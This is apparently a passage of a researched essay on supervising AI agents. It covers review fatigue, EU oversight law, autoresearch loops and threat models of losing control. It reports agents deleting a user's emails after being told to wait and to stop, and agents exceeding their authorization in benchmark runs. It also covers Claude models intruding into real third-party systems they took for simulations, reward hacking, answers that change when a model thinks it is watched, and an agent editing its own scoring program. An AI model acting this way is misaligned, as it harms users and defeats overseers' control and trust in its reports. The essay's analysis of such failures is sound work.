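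Their paper reviews other research and doesn't include a new experiment. Some of the evidence is about activities other than programming. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The paper supports the concern about skills but doesn't establish how much skill programmers lose by using auto mode.

They propose many remedies, including these:

- People could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
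- An agent could finish a sensible unit of work and present all of its changes together.
- Staff could regularly do some of the work without AI, and take breaks from supervising it.
- A company could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

Anthropic's tester study used the last of these methods once, to compare people with a classifier. A company could use it regularly to find out when its own reviewers need a rest. Planted errors might also make people more alert, as the players in Wauters's game were, because they would expect to find something.

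Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals have drawbacks. People may dislike tools that make them think harder, and measuring how carefully employees review is a form of workplace surveillance. They object to designs that require people to supervise but give them little help doing it. Their remedies include automatic checks, so they don't oppose classifiers as such.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to read, while an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough as agents change. To the objection that better explanations would solve the problem, they reply that people seldom read explanations closely and may trust a system more because it provides them. Most players in the permission game approved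 the harmful script with its contents displayed above the prompt, which supports this second reply.

They also reject the idea that better-behaved models will soon make oversight unnecessary, because it depends on progress that nobody has yet demonstrated. The prompt injection results show that models can become very hard to attack this way, but an agent that ignores every hidden instruction can still misunderstand its user.

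### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider must supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to intervene.

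These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products such as machinery and medical devices.

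Helping a programmer write code isn't in itself one of the listed uses, so Article 14 probably won't apply to most Claude Code sessions. It could apply if a company used a similar agent to reject job applicants. The article requires "appropriate and proportionate" oversight, but these provisions don't require a person to approve every action. A company could let a classifier handle routine steps and have a recruiter review the rejections. If the recruiter approved 97% of the rejections, the company would still need to check whether the recruiter was reading them, perhaps by adding a few applications that the agent had wrongly rejected.

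## Agents that acted when told to wait for a person

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent to her main email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

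Yue could see this happening on her phone. Willison describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, the last time in capitals, while it keeps issuing commands. One command includes the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She eventually ran to the agent's host computer and stopped it there.

The agent in this inbox still needed Yue's permission and went ahead without it. Nobody had built a substitute to make her decisions, whereas Claude Code's auto mode hands a user's decisions to a classifier. Yue could read the commands as they ran, but she couldn't do anything about them from her phone.

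### What the test inbox didn't test

Like Claude Code, OpenClaw replaces the older part of a very long session with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. That would have left the agent with only the task of tidying the inbox.

The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The test showed that the agent waited while it could still read the instruction, and running it for more weeks would have shown the same thing. Yue could have learned more by filling the inbox with old newsletters until compaction occurred. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) likewise recommends forcing a reset in a trial environment to see what the agent does next.

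The lost instruction may not fully explain the deletions. Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, and it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). But her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer even if the rule had been missing while it was deleting. Yue also said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

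Compaction also can't explain why the agent kept going after three new messages telling it to stop. The screenshot doesn't show whether the messages reached the model too late or the model processed them and continued anyway.

Whatever the cause, Yue's limit existed only as a sentence in a conversation. If the agent's account had been able to read mail but not delete it, the limit would have held even if a summary of the conversation left it out.

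### Overstepping in one run out of five

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with an invented case much like Yue's. A user called Emily asks an agent which emails she could delete and finds that it has already deleted a few. They were only promotions, so the agent's behaviour would pass a test for harm. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, call it a failure because Emily had asked only for suggestions.

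They define each task by a contract with three parts,

A = (I, C, O).

Each task has a user instruction, a list of outcomes that count as finishing, and a list of actions outside the assignment. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action on the second list, whether or not it finishes the task or does any harm. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the right fix, so it has completed the task but exceeded its authority.

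The researchers collected 44 real cases of overstepping from forums, news reports and other sources, and used AI models to expand them into 286 tasks in ten areas, from travel to healthcare. An agent could finish every task without overstepping, but no technical barrier prevented it from overstepping. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused anything outside the assignment. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three programs for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs.

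The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest, at 10.5%, for a combination of model, effort and program that used GPT-5.6 Sol, and highest, at 26.6%, for one that used GLM 5.3.

| Comparison | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would or wouldn't cause direct harm | 17.9% | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% | 23.5% |
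| Agent did or didn't consult the user before finishing | 14.0% | 21.6% |

The difference between the harmful and harmless versions could easily be chance. More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol and made Claude Sonnet 5 slightly worse. The result for ordinary pressure is more surprising, because security work on agents tends to focus on attackers. Ordinary pressures included vague instructions, a permitted route with more steps than the forbidden one, and so much material that the agent could lose track of an early limit, as Yue's agent apparently did.

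The one-in-five rate may not apply to everyday jobs, because the researchers built the tasks around known temptations, used imitation services and stopped each run after about five minutes or 35 turns. They may also have missed some forbidden actions, because they counted only those they had listed in advance.

They also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If each run had independently had a 19.2% chance of overstepping, that would have happened in about 47% of the sets (1 − 0.808³). Assuming that these 30 tasks were about as likely as the rest to lead to overstepping, an agent that repeats a task will probably do as it did before, whether it overstepped or stayed within bounds. A trial run is therefore worth doing, but only if it resembles the real job.

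Agents overstepped less in runs where they asked the user, but the study can't establish that asking was the cause. An agent that was more cautious in a given run might both ask and behave better. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people, who may be asleep or tired of answering, before anyone credits the difference to asking. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both contacted the user and overstepped, it made contact only after its first forbidden action.

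*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) looks more closely at whether agents take unauthorised shortcuts to save effort. Each of its 648 test cases offers such a shortcut alongside a permitted method that takes some work, so the agent never needs the shortcut to do the job.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic published several reviews in 2026 of cases in which its Claude models had acted on real systems without permission. The October review covered Anthropic's own tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. In most of the cases, it got around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, and in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about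 a homicide (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic judged these cases less severe than earlier ones.

The earlier cases came from security exercises in which a model has to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic examined four of them in September. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the internet open. All four models got into systems belonging to real third parties.

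Claude Mythos 5 kept describing what it found as part of the simulation. Anthropic later showed these findings, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model that hadn't seen the rest of the run. The copies labelled 79% of the findings as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. An unreleased research model did better but had the same bias. It labelled 31% of its evidence as real, while fresh copies labelled 66% as real.

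Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company it had reached as real but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic replayed the run with extra evidence that the company was real, the model behaved much as before. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut its activity by about two-thirds, and a firm message from the user ended it.

This matters for any agent that works mostly in emulators. The thermostat's owner might let an agent turn the simulated heating to maximum all night to see what breaks. If the owner connects the real thermostat under the same name in the morning, the same command will heat a real house. A better emulator leaves the agent with fewer clues about the switch.

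Even an agent that weighs the evidence perfectly can get this wrong. Suppose 99 of its 100 sessions run in the emulator, and it notices something ten times as likely on a real device. The chance that the device is real is then

(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%.

The agent would be right to think it is probably in the emulator. But if a successful test there is worth 1 and damaging a real device is worth −100, the expected value of going ahead is about 0.91 − 9.17, or −8.3. With these numbers, the agent should go ahead only if the chance that the device is real is below about 1%.

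Anthropic paused a replay of Mythos 5's run and asked the model for this probability, and it gave 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

Telling the agent whether its environment is real or simulated helps only if the information is correct, and in these exercises it was wrong. A stronger safeguard is to make the mistake impossible, for example by giving the thermostat's agent no network connection to the real device and a password that works only on the emulator. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. After the October review, it removed live web access from its internal evaluations.

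The same confusion makes it hard to tell how much newer models have improved. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and found severely harmful actions in 82% of Mythos 5's runs, 31% of Claude Opus 5's and 33% of Claude Mythos 5.1's. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the results don't show what they would do to a real company.

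A model's belief that nothing is real can also mislead its monitors. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. This is good evidence that auto mode is right to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier.

### Why they didn't stop

Lost instructions are the most likely explanation for what happened to Yue's inbox, but they explain little about the other cases. One of the three programs in the study by Zhang and colleagues never compacted its context, and its agents overstepped in 19.7% of runs, about the same rate as in the other two. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions had never specified which systems were off limits.

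An instruction can also become less effective while it is still in the model's context. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Its recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the reminder did.

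Training that rewards finished tasks could lead agents to press on in this way. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted, is the main reason some models try to leave their test environments more than others. It deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that a model could cheat on. That version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

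The evidence is mixed, though. Mild forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between how many tasks an agent finished and how often it overstepped. That is a weak test, because three of the four models finished nearly the same share of tasks, about 95%.

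A third possibility is that the agents were avoiding human interference in general, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts of capable agents with almost any goal. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator thezvi interprets similar incidents at OpenAI as early forms of instrumental convergence, because the models got around instructions and restrictions to finish their tasks. Many of the cases here fit the term if it covers any useful step that a person had ruled out.

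A tendency to avoid being stopped is a stronger claim, and one of the four incidents is evidence against it, because the model repeatedly tried to end its own task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that the task was now impossible. Its first command to end the task failed because of a fault in Anthropic's setup, and it tried seven more times during the run. It began exploring only after the first failure, and it ended up in a stranger's computer.

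The research model also lost its target partway through, when the environment shut the machine down on schedule. Anthropic replayed this with one added instruction, which said the model could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason if a fault made the task impossible. When replayed from that point, the model quit within four turns every time. When replayed from a later point, after it had spent a long time debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

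Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise, but it was examining its own models and has commissioned an independent investigation from METR. However, one small result suggests that Mythos 5 held back somewhat when it thought the testers would read its answers. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

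Yue's agent is harder to judge because nobody has published its reasoning from when her messages arrived. The simplest explanation for the other cases is that the models kept working because they had a task and no easy, permitted way to stop.

### Asking again when the task changes

*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes that an agent should need new authorization whenever its task changes materially. An agent can pursue a legitimate goal through a workaround that nobody approved. Soto therefore wants the system around the agent to decide whether the new action is allowed, because an agent trying to finish its task is a poor judge of that.

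Opus 4.7 illustrates why the question of authorization should come from outside the agent. In replays of its run, it raised ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized, it usually answered yes. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not extend that far.

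Installing new display code on the real thermostat is a material change, while editing that code for the fortieth time is still the same task. In Yue's case, the material change was going from suggesting a deletion to making it. In both cases, the person could name the boundary beforehand, and the software could enforce it by refusing the install or delete command until the person approves. It is harder to write a rule for a change that nobody foresaw, such as a target that disappears at midnight.

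Zava would treat compaction or a reset as a new session for permissions, even if the task is unchanged. The system would reload the task and its limits before the agent could use a tool again. Zava quotes an OpenAI report from October in which an agent, after a reset, began an unrelated and malicious email task and wrote scripts for it, though it never ran them. Reloading requires only a stored copy, so no person has to be available. It would probably have restored Yue's instruction. But given how quickly Mythos 5's reminder lost its effect, a reloaded instruction may work for only a few turns, so the system should also block the actions it forbids.

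Companies have begun to sell controls of this sort. *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification* (Anthony, 2026) describes a product from the password company 1Password that checks each task, grants access only when the agent needs it, and keeps passwords hidden from the model. An agent that drifted from one task to another would then lack the access it needed for the second.

Requiring fresh authorization brings back the wait that emulators and automatic reviewers were meant to remove. If the thermostat's owner has to approve only the final installation and the agent finishes overnight, waiting until breakfast does almost no harm. The wait is worse when something changes early in the work, because an agent that loses its target at one in the morning may do nothing until seven.

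The figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much waiting it takes to prevent one case of overstepping. If asking really did lower the rate from 21.6% to 14.0%, it would prevent one case in about every 13 runs. With one ten-minute question per run, that is a little over two hours of waiting for each case prevented. The wait is well worth it if the agent would have deleted an inbox, but not if it would only have added a reaction to its user's own code. This is another reason to ask only before changes that matter, in addition to the risk that people stop reading the questions.

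The owner can avoid some of the delay by approving foreseeable changes in advance or leaving the agent a second job to do while it waits. When no one is available, the agent should be able to save its work and end the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that forces a stop if a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The replays of the research model suggest that an agent will often end the run by itself if its instructions offer that option early enough.

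## Machine-learning research that runs overnight against a score

In instructions quoted by Verdent, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tells his research agent not to ask whether to continue once its experiments have begun, because the person might be asleep. Summer Yue, by contrast, told her agent to wait for her approval.

Karpathy released the system, called autoresearch, in March 2026. It looks for better ways to train a small language model. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) describes a loop that repeats all night:

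1. The agent changes the training program, for example by altering the model's design.
2. It runs the changed program for exactly five minutes to train a model.
3. A fixed evaluation program scores the model.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the previous version.

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent runs about 12 an hour, or about 100 a night.

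Researchers used to do all of this by hand. In autoresearch, the score replaces their observation and judgement, and they give permission for the whole night in their written instructions. They learn what happened from a log in the morning. Karpathy chose to take himself out of the loop, and VentureBeat quotes his goal of making progress "without any of your own involvement".

He kept control of the instructions and the score by dividing the work among three files.

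| File | What it does | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| prepare.py | Prepares the data and calculates the score | Nobody, while the research runs |
| train.py | Defines the model and trains it | The agent |
| program.md | Tells the agent what to do and what to leave alone | The person |

However, Karpathy advises users to disable all of the agent's permission checks. The rule against editing prepare.py is then only an instruction, like Yue's rule.

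### 700 experiments and 20 improvements

In one night, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a later two-day run, it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped, as Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*.

Karpathy then applied the agent's improvements to a larger model. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, his training program, records how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The improvements cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%.

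Some of the 20 changes may have been useless. If 1% of useless changes improve the score by luck, 700 experiments will produce about seven false improvements. Karpathy partly addressed this by training the larger model five times, and its average result was well above GPT-2's. He had good reason to repeat the run, because when he trained the previous record-holder seven times with identical settings, three of the models fell short of GPT-2. But he tested all the changes together, so he couldn't tell which ones helped.

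People had found a bigger improvement less than a week earlier. A contributor called ddudek suggested training on a different collection of text, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried other collections many times without success. The agent in the public version of autoresearch couldn't have made this change, because the data is in the file it isn't allowed to edit.

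Karpathy also decided how much to shorten the training once the agent had made it more efficient. People still decide which changes to accept into nanochat. They can reject a faster version if it makes the code much longer or works for only one size of model.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that search automatically for better models. He replied that his agent is far more powerful because it can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments.

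The method also works on other programs, as long as a computer can score them quickly. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a version of it to speed up Liquid, the company's template language. Willison counted 93 saved changes from around 120 experiments. The agent checked each experiment with Liquid's test suite and a speed measurement.

An overnight run can also be wasted. *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, by the chip company Cerebras, describes an agent that was supposed to reduce a program's memory use. By morning it had switched to studying how few weights (the numbers a model learns in training) a model needs. Twelve hours of computing had gone into the wrong problem, and somebody could have noticed the change with a quick look at the log before bed.

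### Agents that rewrite other agents' harnesses

The next step is for agents to improve the software that runs other agents. Engineers call this software a harness. It decides what a language model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. (A test harness does a different job: it runs a program and checks the result.)

An engineer named Haldar spent days improving a harness by hand. He ran a set of tests, asked Claude Code to analyse the failures, changed the harness and ran the tests again. He writes in *Meta-Harness* that he came to regret not automating the process.

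Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had already built a system that does so. Claude Code reads the code, scores and detailed logs of every harness tried so far, then writes new ones. A typical run tries about 60. On a text classification task, the median harness got 50.0% of answers right when the agent could read the logs, and 34.6% when it could read only the code and scores.

On test questions the agent hadn't seen, its best harness for that task scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed one. The evidence from a set of 89 programming tasks is weaker. The agent's harness completed 76.4% of them and a leading human-designed one 74.7%, a difference of between one and two tasks. Lee and colleagues looked for answers copied into the code, but they used the same 89 tasks to develop and test the harness, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new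 ones.

Kahn points out that autoresearch isn't quite self-improvement, because the agent improves a much smaller model instead of itself. Meta-Harness comes closer, because in the programming test Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a better harness for the same model. But the model's weights didn't change, so it was no more capable when it wrote the next harness.

thirdlayer's *AutoAgent* applies Karpathy's design to harnesses. A person writes the instructions, and an agent edits the harness overnight, keeping each change that raises the test score. One section of the harness is off limits. It connects the harness to the tests and records what the agent under test does, so an agent that changed it could alter both the score and the log that a person would use to check the score.

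AutoAgent labels this section as fixed but keeps it in the same file that the agent edits. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent can write only to the harness and must request each evaluation through a separate set of functions.

### Changing the score, or changing what it measures

A mistake in the scoring program does more lasting damage than a mistake in the program it scores. Suppose an agent spends the night improving a thermostat's heating program. The score is the percentage of hours in which the room stays within one degree of the chosen temperature, over eight mild and two frosty simulated nights.

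The agent makes a change that helps on mild nights but works badly in frost. The simulated sensor sometimes misses readings on frosty nights, so the agent also edits the scoring program to skip any night with missing data.

| | Mild nights | Frosty nights | All ten nights | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| After | 95% | 30% | 82% | 95% |

The score rises by seven points while the heating gets six points worse. Skipping incomplete data is common, so the agent may not have been trying to cheat, unlike the models that exploited flawed tests.

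If the agent had changed only the heating program, the score would have fallen to 82% and the loop would have discarded the change. But with the frosty nights gone, the loop can't detect this fault or any later one that appears only in frost, so it will keep every change that helps on mild nights, even if the change leaves the house cold in January.

People sometimes have good reasons to change how a score is calculated. When Karpathy switched to the new collection of text, nanochat's score improved from 0.746 to 0.719. He warned readers not to compare these numbers, because the text used for scoring had changed too. He could still judge the new version by a separate measure, the comparison with GPT-2. The thermostat's owner could similarly compare the two heating programs by scoring each with both versions of the scoring program.

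Even when the scoring method stays fixed, a higher score can overstate how much a system's abilities have grown. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses produced by Meta-Harness repeatedly on each task. On a set of legal tasks, the new harness raised the success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by only three points. The new harness had mostly become more reliable on tasks that the old one could already solve.

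On one set of hard questions, a new harness solved more than the old one with a single attempt at each question, but fewer with up to 128 attempts. Somebody who asks each question once would prefer the new harness, but a researcher who needs just one solution to a hard problem and can make many attempts might be better off with the old one. The loop can't account for these different needs if its score is the average success rate.

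### What people still add

In *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape*, Yad Konrad studied his own part in a long project in which agents worked from papers by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He counted 40 prompts he had typed to the lead agent, which took 1,026 turns, or about 26 per prompt. By his count, he changed the project's direction in eight of the prompts, asked how the work was going in about ten, and reviewed or approved it in about five.

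In the clearest example, the agents were publishing a separate branch, or parallel copy of the project's code, for every small piece of work, which would have left 72 branches cluttering the project. Other agents had checked the quality of each piece but not how the team was organised. Konrad objected in capital letters, and the lead agent reorganised the work within seven minutes.

Konrad classified the prompts himself. The eight include the one that started the project and one that told the agents to stop relying on him. Nobody ran the project without him for comparison, so there is no way to tell from the log how much worse it would have gone. He suggests that the lead agent might have caught the branch problem if it had reviewed its methods after each batch of work.

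People may no longer have an advantage in choosing experiments once the question is settled. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated this skill from programming. An AI model or a human expert described each experiment, and a separate coding agent wrote the code and ran it. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight machine-learning tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. They compared each model with the best expert attempt, using

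compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs,

where both times are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it could typically reach in about 17 hours a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which makes the size of the advantage uncertain. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to plan their experiments, so a researcher working with a model might do better than either alone.

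But people had chosen the problems and written the scoring programs, which took about 30 hours per task. They had also chosen tasks for their quick, clear results. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom by having six models read seven recent papers and propose 415 experiments of their own. Other agents then ran the experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them as sound, valuable and new.

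The agents were worse at deciding which of these to run. Their top choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment each agent wrote down first. The sample of papers is small, and human judges might have preferred different experiments. Still, an agent that can't rank its own ideas needs to run more of them, which is less practical if each takes a month instead of five minutes.

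Companies still leave the larger choices to people. As Kanke notes, METR's 2026 assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies found no sign that any company relied on the agents to set its research priorities or spending.

People also remain involved in most of the detailed work, at least at Google DeepMind. According to the news site Decrypt, the lab reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That involvement could range from typing one sentence to writing half the code. Konrad's whole project would presumably count as human-steered, even though it ran for two nights while he slept.

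### From research loops to loss of control

Some researchers fear that loops like these could end in catastrophe. They expect agents to speed up AI research so much that people understand less and less of what changes. Errors or unwanted aims could then pass unnoticed into new models, which would do more of the research on their successors. If each generation arrived sooner than the last, people would also have less time to step in.

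There is good evidence that agents can speed up some research. On TasteVal's tasks, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choices of experiments alone would be enough to set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that their eight tasks resemble research at the leading companies. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have not shown a similar acceleration.

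The evidence that people will understand less is more limited. Engineers who used AI in Anthropic's trial scored lower on a quiz about their code, and HumanLayer's engineers struggled to repair a program they had stopped reading. Karpathy requires contributors to *nanochat* (2025) to declare any substantial AI-written parts that they don't fully understand, so he apparently expects some. But autoresearch's agent edits a single file in a program of 630 lines, and a person could read its 20 successful changes quickly. Leading companies' training programs are far larger, and none of these examples measures how well the companies' staff understand them.

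Ordinary errors can pass from one model to the next. Karpathy's improvements came from experiments on a small model and were then used in a larger one, and an undetected fault could have carried over too. Training against a flawed score can also make a model more dangerous, as happened when Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks it could cheat on. If an agent accidentally introduced such a flaw and nobody noticed, the next model could be worse without any person or agent intending it.

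The idea that an agent would deliberately give its successor unwanted aims is conjecture. To do so, the agent would need a lasting aim of its own, a way to train that aim into another model, and a way to get the result past the company's tests. None of the research loops described here shows an agent attempting this, and the power-seeking theorems don't establish that trained models would try.

The idea that people would have less time to intervene is also mostly conjecture, though the arithmetic behind it is simple. Suppose a company needs 60 days to find a serious fault in a new model. If it trains a successor every 180 days, it can fix the fault before the next model inherits it. If it trains one every 20 days, three more models may have inherited the fault by the time the company finds it.

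Testing might get faster too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe agents that outperformed human researchers on the safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Progress on this problem could help people supervise models more capable than themselves. However, people would still need to check the agents' findings, and a fault in the agents could affect the safety research.

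The four steps contribute unequally to the disagreement. Suppose someone gives faster research a probability of 90%, declining understanding 60%, the inheritance of dangerous aims 5%, and failure to intervene in time 50%, with each figure assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all four is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4%.

Raising only the inheritance figure to 50% makes the total 13.5%. Two people who agree about everything researchers have measured so far could therefore still make estimates of the danger that differ tenfold.

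### Computing, physical experiments and institutions

Sceptics reply that research has always been held back by more than thinking and programming. Autoresearch would run only about 12 experiments an hour even if its agent could think instantly, because each experiment takes five minutes to run.

Suppose experiments take up 60% of the time in a research project, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. The whole project becomes only

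1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6

times as fast. Even if everything else took no time at all, the figure couldn't exceed 1.7.

An agent can raise this limit by choosing better experiments, because it then needs fewer of them. If the agents in the example also matched Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3, the project would be about 3.3 times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn measure compute efficiency because doubling it has the same effect on experiments as doubling the speed of the hardware.

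Physical experiments are harder to speed up. When DeCarlo repaired his light bulbs, better tests could have reduced the number of trips to the lamp, but not the time each reset took. Research on medicines or new computer chips may involve months of waiting. AI research mostly avoids such waits because its experiments run on existing computers, but building more computers still involves them.

Google DeepMind's experience so far supports the sceptics. According to Decrypt, the lab reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, despite the amount of code AI was writing. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because AI's help could be large without yet changing the overall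 rate of progress, or the rate could have changed between the two statements.

Institutions also slow research, because people have to approve budgets, review results and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. These delays give people time to find faults, but people can also choose to remove them. A company can drop a review much faster than it can get more computing power, which may mean waiting years for a data centre.
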